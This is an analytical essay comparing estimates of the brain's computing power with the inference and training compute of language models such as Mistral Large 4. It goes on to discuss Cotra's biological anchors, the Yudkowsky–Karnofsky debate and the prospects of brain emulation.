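Carlsmith concluded in 2020 that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match a human brain's performance. He had few capable AI systems to compare that estimate with. Language models built without modelling a brain can now write software, analyse business documents and work through physics problems. The computing power these models use is evidence about the brain-based estimates, at least for the tasks they can do.

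### The running cost of Mistral Large 4

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. For each token, the model passes numbers through a network of connections whose strengths, called parameters, are set during training. Each parameter in use takes about two operations, one to multiply an incoming number by the parameter and one to add the result to a total.

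The companies that make the most capable models rarely disclose their parameter counts, but the French company Mistral does. Its largest model, Mistral Large 4, came out in October 2026. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) reports that it has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. The model is a "mixture of experts". Its network contains 128 specialised parts, and each step uses only four of them plus one shared part, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

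49 × 10^9 parameters × 2 operations ≈ 10^11 FLOP per token

10^11 FLOP × 50 tokens per second = 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s

The speed of 50 tokens per second is an assumption, and probably a little low. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured Mistral's previous large model at 69 to 138 tokens per second, depending on the host. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* gives 78 tokens per second for a Chinese model that also has 49 billion active parameters. At 138 tokens per second, Mistral Large 4 would need 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The calculation also leaves out the work of relating each new token to the text before it, which is small for a short question but grows with the length of the text.

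At 50 tokens per second, the model uses 1/200 of Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. Even at the higher speed, it uses about 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of the range he finds plausible, which runs from 10^13 to 10^17. This is consistent with his estimate, because he was estimating how much computing power is enough, and he points out that the most efficient way to perform a task doesn't have to resemble the brain's.

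The model needs more hardware for memory than for arithmetic. At one byte per parameter, it would fill the memory of four NVIDIA Rubin chips, and Mistral's examples run it on eight processors. To write 50 tokens per second, the program must fetch about 2.5 terabytes of parameters per second, an eighth of what one Rubin chip can read. The arithmetic takes only an eight-hundredth of that chip's rated speed. Companies therefore run many conversations on the same chips at once, so they can use each parameter several times after fetching it.

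### Which human tasks the comparison covers

Carlsmith's example of a cognitive task is solving complex software problems, which Mistral Large 4 can sometimes do. Mistral reports that the model scored 61.7 per cent on DeepSWE, a programming test, and 93 per cent on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*. The model scored only 28.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4, which tests operating a computer through typed commands.

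Those are the company's own figures. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* provides independent ones from an index of nine tests, including office work, software engineering, professional documents and physics. Mistral Large 4 scores 26 on the index at its highest reasoning setting. A person would do all nine tests at a computer, so the comparison covers only part of what people do at a desk.

Where the model succeeds at a task, about 10^13 FLOP/s or less is enough for that task. Its failures are harder to interpret because they might come from too small a network, too little training or the wrong kind of training, and we can't tell which from a test score.

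### What the per-second figure leaves out

Current models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In Artificial Analysis' measurements, Mistral Large 4 at its highest setting takes 64 seconds to begin its answer and writes for 20 minutes on an average task from the index. At 50 tokens per second, that is 60,000 tokens, which take 6 × 10^15 FLOP to write. A brain that performed 10^15 FLOP/s would use as much in six seconds. Reading 600,000 tokens of documents for a task would add 6 × 10^16 FLOP.

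Reasoning for longer improves the results without changing the operations per second. At its medium setting, the same model takes 14.8 minutes per task and scores 23, compared with 26 when it reasons for longer. The FLOP/s figure alone therefore doesn't reflect the extra computation needed for the higher score.

Users can also run many copies of a model at once, each working on part of a problem. Two hundred copies of Mistral Large 4 would need 10^15 FLOP/s in total. If a task takes 200 copies, that total is the fair figure to compare with the estimates.

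The model takes in text and images and produces text, so it has no counterpart to the brain's control of the body. Carrying a full cup across a kitchen requires continuous adjustments, and a robot can't wait 64 seconds to make one. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons, though most of them are tiny cells with few synapses. An estimate for the whole brain therefore includes a lot of computation that may hardly be needed for writing code.

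People also keep learning. Mistral Large 4 can process up to a million tokens at once, but its parameters stay the same after training, so it doesn't retain what it processes. The extra computing needed for continued learning would be manageable. Adjusting a network's parameters takes about six operations per parameter for each token instead of two, which would raise the total to 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The difficulty, as with Spaun, is learning new things without losing existing abilities.

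Finally, Mistral Large 4 is far from the most capable model available. Chinese open models rank above it on the index, according to news.at, and the strongest closed models may be much larger. To use 10^15 FLOP/s at 50 tokens per second, a model would need 10 trillion active parameters, about 200 times as many as Mistral's. Outsiders can't rule out that some closed models have a large fraction of that many, so nobody can tell from public information how much computing power the best performance takes.

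### How Cotra turned a brain estimate into a training estimate

A computer as powerful as a brain still needs software. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who made well-known forecasts of when computers would match the brain, needed separate arguments about how people would write that software. Carlsmith observes that machine learning makes the difficulty of producing it easier to quantify, because training turns computing power and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. Training involves running the system repeatedly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go by playing about 5 million games against itself. A system that needs more computing power to run therefore usually needs more to train.

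Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra based a forecast on this connection in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra raised Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s to about 10^16 because she expected early AI systems to be less efficient than brains. She then assigned weights to six hypotheses about training compute, each anchored to something in biology.

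| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as one brain performs from birth to about age 32 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and slow feedback | 10% |
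| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems performed during evolution | 10% |

She reserved the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that training would need more than any of these.

The three horizon anchors estimate training compute by multiplying the FLOP/s needed to run the network by the number of training examples and the length of each example in seconds. Suppose a network uses 10^16 FLOP/s and needs 10^14 examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10^30 FLOP. If the network has to act for a million seconds, or about 12 days, before its performance can be measured, training takes 10^36 FLOP.

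An error in Carlsmith's figure would change the lifetime anchor by the same factor but the horizon anchors by more, because Cotra assumed that larger networks also need more examples, with the number rising roughly as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters. For the horizon anchors, a tenfold error in the compute needed to run a network would become about a sixtyfold error in the compute needed to train it.

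The evolution anchor doesn't use the human figure. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals with nervous systems were alive at any time, that each performed about 10^4 FLOP/s, as a tiny worm might, and that this went on for about 10^16 seconds. Multiplying these gives a total of 10^41 FLOP for the whole of evolution. This is close to the 2008 roadmap's 10^43 FLOP/s only by coincidence, since the roadmap's figure is a rate for a single brain.

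Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of computing prices, spending on AI and improvements in algorithms to estimate when transformative AI would become affordable. Her median date was around 2050.

### One lifetime of brain computation

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check against real systems. A person of about 32 has lived for 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s, their brain has performed 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). The table shows how many of these lifetimes each training run equals under different estimates of the brain's computing power.

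| Assumed FLOP/s for a brain | One lifetime, FLOP | GPT-4, in lifetimes | Grok 4, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13, low end of Carlsmith's range | 10^22 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10^15, his central estimate | 10^24 | 20 | 500 |
| 10^17, high end of his range | 10^26 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10^22, electrophysiology in the 2008 roadmap | 10^31 | 0.000002 | 0.00005 |

The last row uses an estimate made for a different purpose, simulating ion channels, which an AI system doesn't need to do. By that estimate, developers would seem to have barely begun to match the computation in one childhood.

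Training GPT-4 took 20 times the central estimate of the computation a brain does in a lifetime, 10^24 FLOP, yet GPT-4 couldn't do most human jobs. If that estimate is right, a lifetime's computation was not enough for transformative AI with the methods of 2023. Cotra had expected this, so she gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 per cent. GPT-3, released the year she wrote, had already taken about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, a third of the lifetime estimate.

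The comparison doesn't show that Grok 4 has learned 500 times as much as a person, or even as much as one. Evolution shaped the structure of a newborn's brain, and the lifetime figure excludes whatever computation that took. People and models also learn from very different material. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day encounters about 350 million words in 10^9 seconds, while developers often train language models on more than 10^13 tokens, over 20,000 times as many words. People also learn through their other senses, which makes up for some of the difference, but they seem to learn much more from each sentence too.

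10^24 FLOP could still be enough. If a brain learns with no more computation than that, at least one method works within that limit, given the head start that evolution provides. Developers don't know that method, but they may find another that needs less computation.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach of estimating AI's computing needs from the brain. He pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use power so differently that one's consumption is almost no guide to the other's. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of computation, because the number of operations a task takes depends on the method, and people who don't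 yet know the method can't work out the number from a brain that uses a different one.

He also expected human-level AI to come from methods that didn't exist in 2020. If he was right, extrapolating from the efficiency of 2020 networks would miss the largest uncertainty.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, answered a few weeks later in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He agreed that the anchors can't pinpoint when transformative AI will arrive, but he thought they could provide bounds. Natural selection produced human intelligence by blind trial and error. If that took 10^41 FLOP, engineers who can choose what to try and learn from their failures should need less. So if 10^41 FLOP ever becomes affordable, transformative AI will probably have arrived by then.

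This bound is weaker than it looks. Cotra's calculation counts only nervous systems, and engineers who repeated evolution would also have to simulate a world for the animals to live in. Evolution may also have been lucky. Its success on Earth doesn't rule this out, because intelligent beings can only find themselves on a planet where it succeeded, however many others it failed on. Even if the bound holds, it is 10^17 times the lifetime figure, so people who accept it can still disagree widely about dates. The lifetime figure isn't a lower bound either, because a machine could learn more efficiently than a person.

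Later evidence favours Yudkowsky on how quickly better methods change the requirement. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the training compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that for language models it had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. Over six years, that rate reduces the requirement about 500-fold, compared with about fivefold if it halves every two and a half years. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. One of her reasons was that AI able to automate AI research might count as transformative, and training it might not require long waits for feedback.

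But the methods of 2020 also went further than Yudkowsky's argument suggested. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* describes DeepSeek V4 Pro as a transformer, a type of network Google researchers introduced in 2017. Much of the progress since GPT-3 has come from training improved versions of this basic design with more computing power and data, roughly as Cotra's framework assumed. Karnofsky's upper bound of 10^41 FLOP has also held so far, but only because it was so high. Developers used around 10^26 FLOP to reach systems that can do a good deal of office and programming work.

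Both sides' arguments therefore support using brain figures with caution. In 2020 these figures were reasonable evidence that useful amounts of computing were within reach, but they are a poor way to choose between forecasts of 2030 and 2050, because that choice depends more on how fast algorithms improve than on anything in neuroscience.

### Does brain emulation still matter as a route to AI?

Copying a brain once appealed to people who wanted human-level AI because it might work even if nobody understood intelligence. It has become less appealing as AI systems have learned to do more human tasks, also without anyone understanding intelligence. A brain emulation could still come before other forms of human-level AI if AI progress stopped for several decades, but neuroscientists have not yet mapped the complete wiring of a mouse brain, let alone simulated one that learns as a mouse does.

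Emulation would also be an expensive way to get work done. At Zanichelli and colleagues' rates, a human brain made of five-compartment neurons needs about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 60,000 times as much as one conversation with Mistral Large 4. Storing it would take about 9,000 Rubin chips. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, running the emulation would cost $18,000 an hour, far more than hiring the person. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens, so an hour of writing at 50 tokens per second costs about 38 cents. A faithful copy could do everything the original person could do at a computer, which the language model can't, but the difference in cost is so large that an emulation would make sense only for work that requires a particular person.

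Running the copy faster than real time wouldn't help much. If it advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, at 100 times real speed the chips have one microsecond to finish each step and exchange spikes, and a single message between chips can take about that long.

Engineers might be able to reduce the computing power an emulation needs by training an artificial network to reproduce its activity, much as they already train small language models to imitate large ones. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is 300 times lower than the five-compartment figure, which suggests there is room for a reduction. But engineers would need a working emulation first, and it would be hard to check that the compressed copy still developed like the original person over months or years. If they cared only about performance on tasks, they could train an ordinary AI system instead.

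Some people who worry about the safety of advanced AI want emulations for a different reason. They hope that a copy of a trustworthy person would keep that person's values, and could supervise AI systems or become more capable without turning against people. This argument holds even if an emulation needs more computing power than an AI system with the same abilities, because it depends on where the copy's values come from. But the copy would have to be unusually faithful. If the rules for changing its synapses were slightly wrong, it could drift away from the original, as a copy of a fly could. The effects of drugs suggest how sensitive people are to such errors. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and other drugs change mood and judgement, while leaving most of the brain's wiring as it was. Even a perfect copy would face circumstances that nobody has faced before,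 and a person's good behaviour in ordinary life is limited evidence of how the copy would behave in them.

This plan also has a timing problem, because emulations can't help to supervise the first very capable AI systems if those systems arrive decades earlier. The plan would work best if governments agreed to halt AI development until an emulation was finished, which would require scanning, modelling and tests on animals.

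AI now looks more likely to lead to brain emulation than brain emulation is to lead to AI. If an expert needs three and a half hours to correct a computer's tracing of one neuron, correcting all 86 billion would take 300 billion hours, so a human connectome is feasible only if software does nearly all of this work. AI could also help to fit the models and design the experiments, but it couldn't remove the physical work of preserving, slicing and imaging a brain. If one microscope needed 80 years to image the 500 cubic millimetres of a mouse brain, it would need about 190,000 years for a human brain, and finishing in ten years would require 19,000 microscopes.
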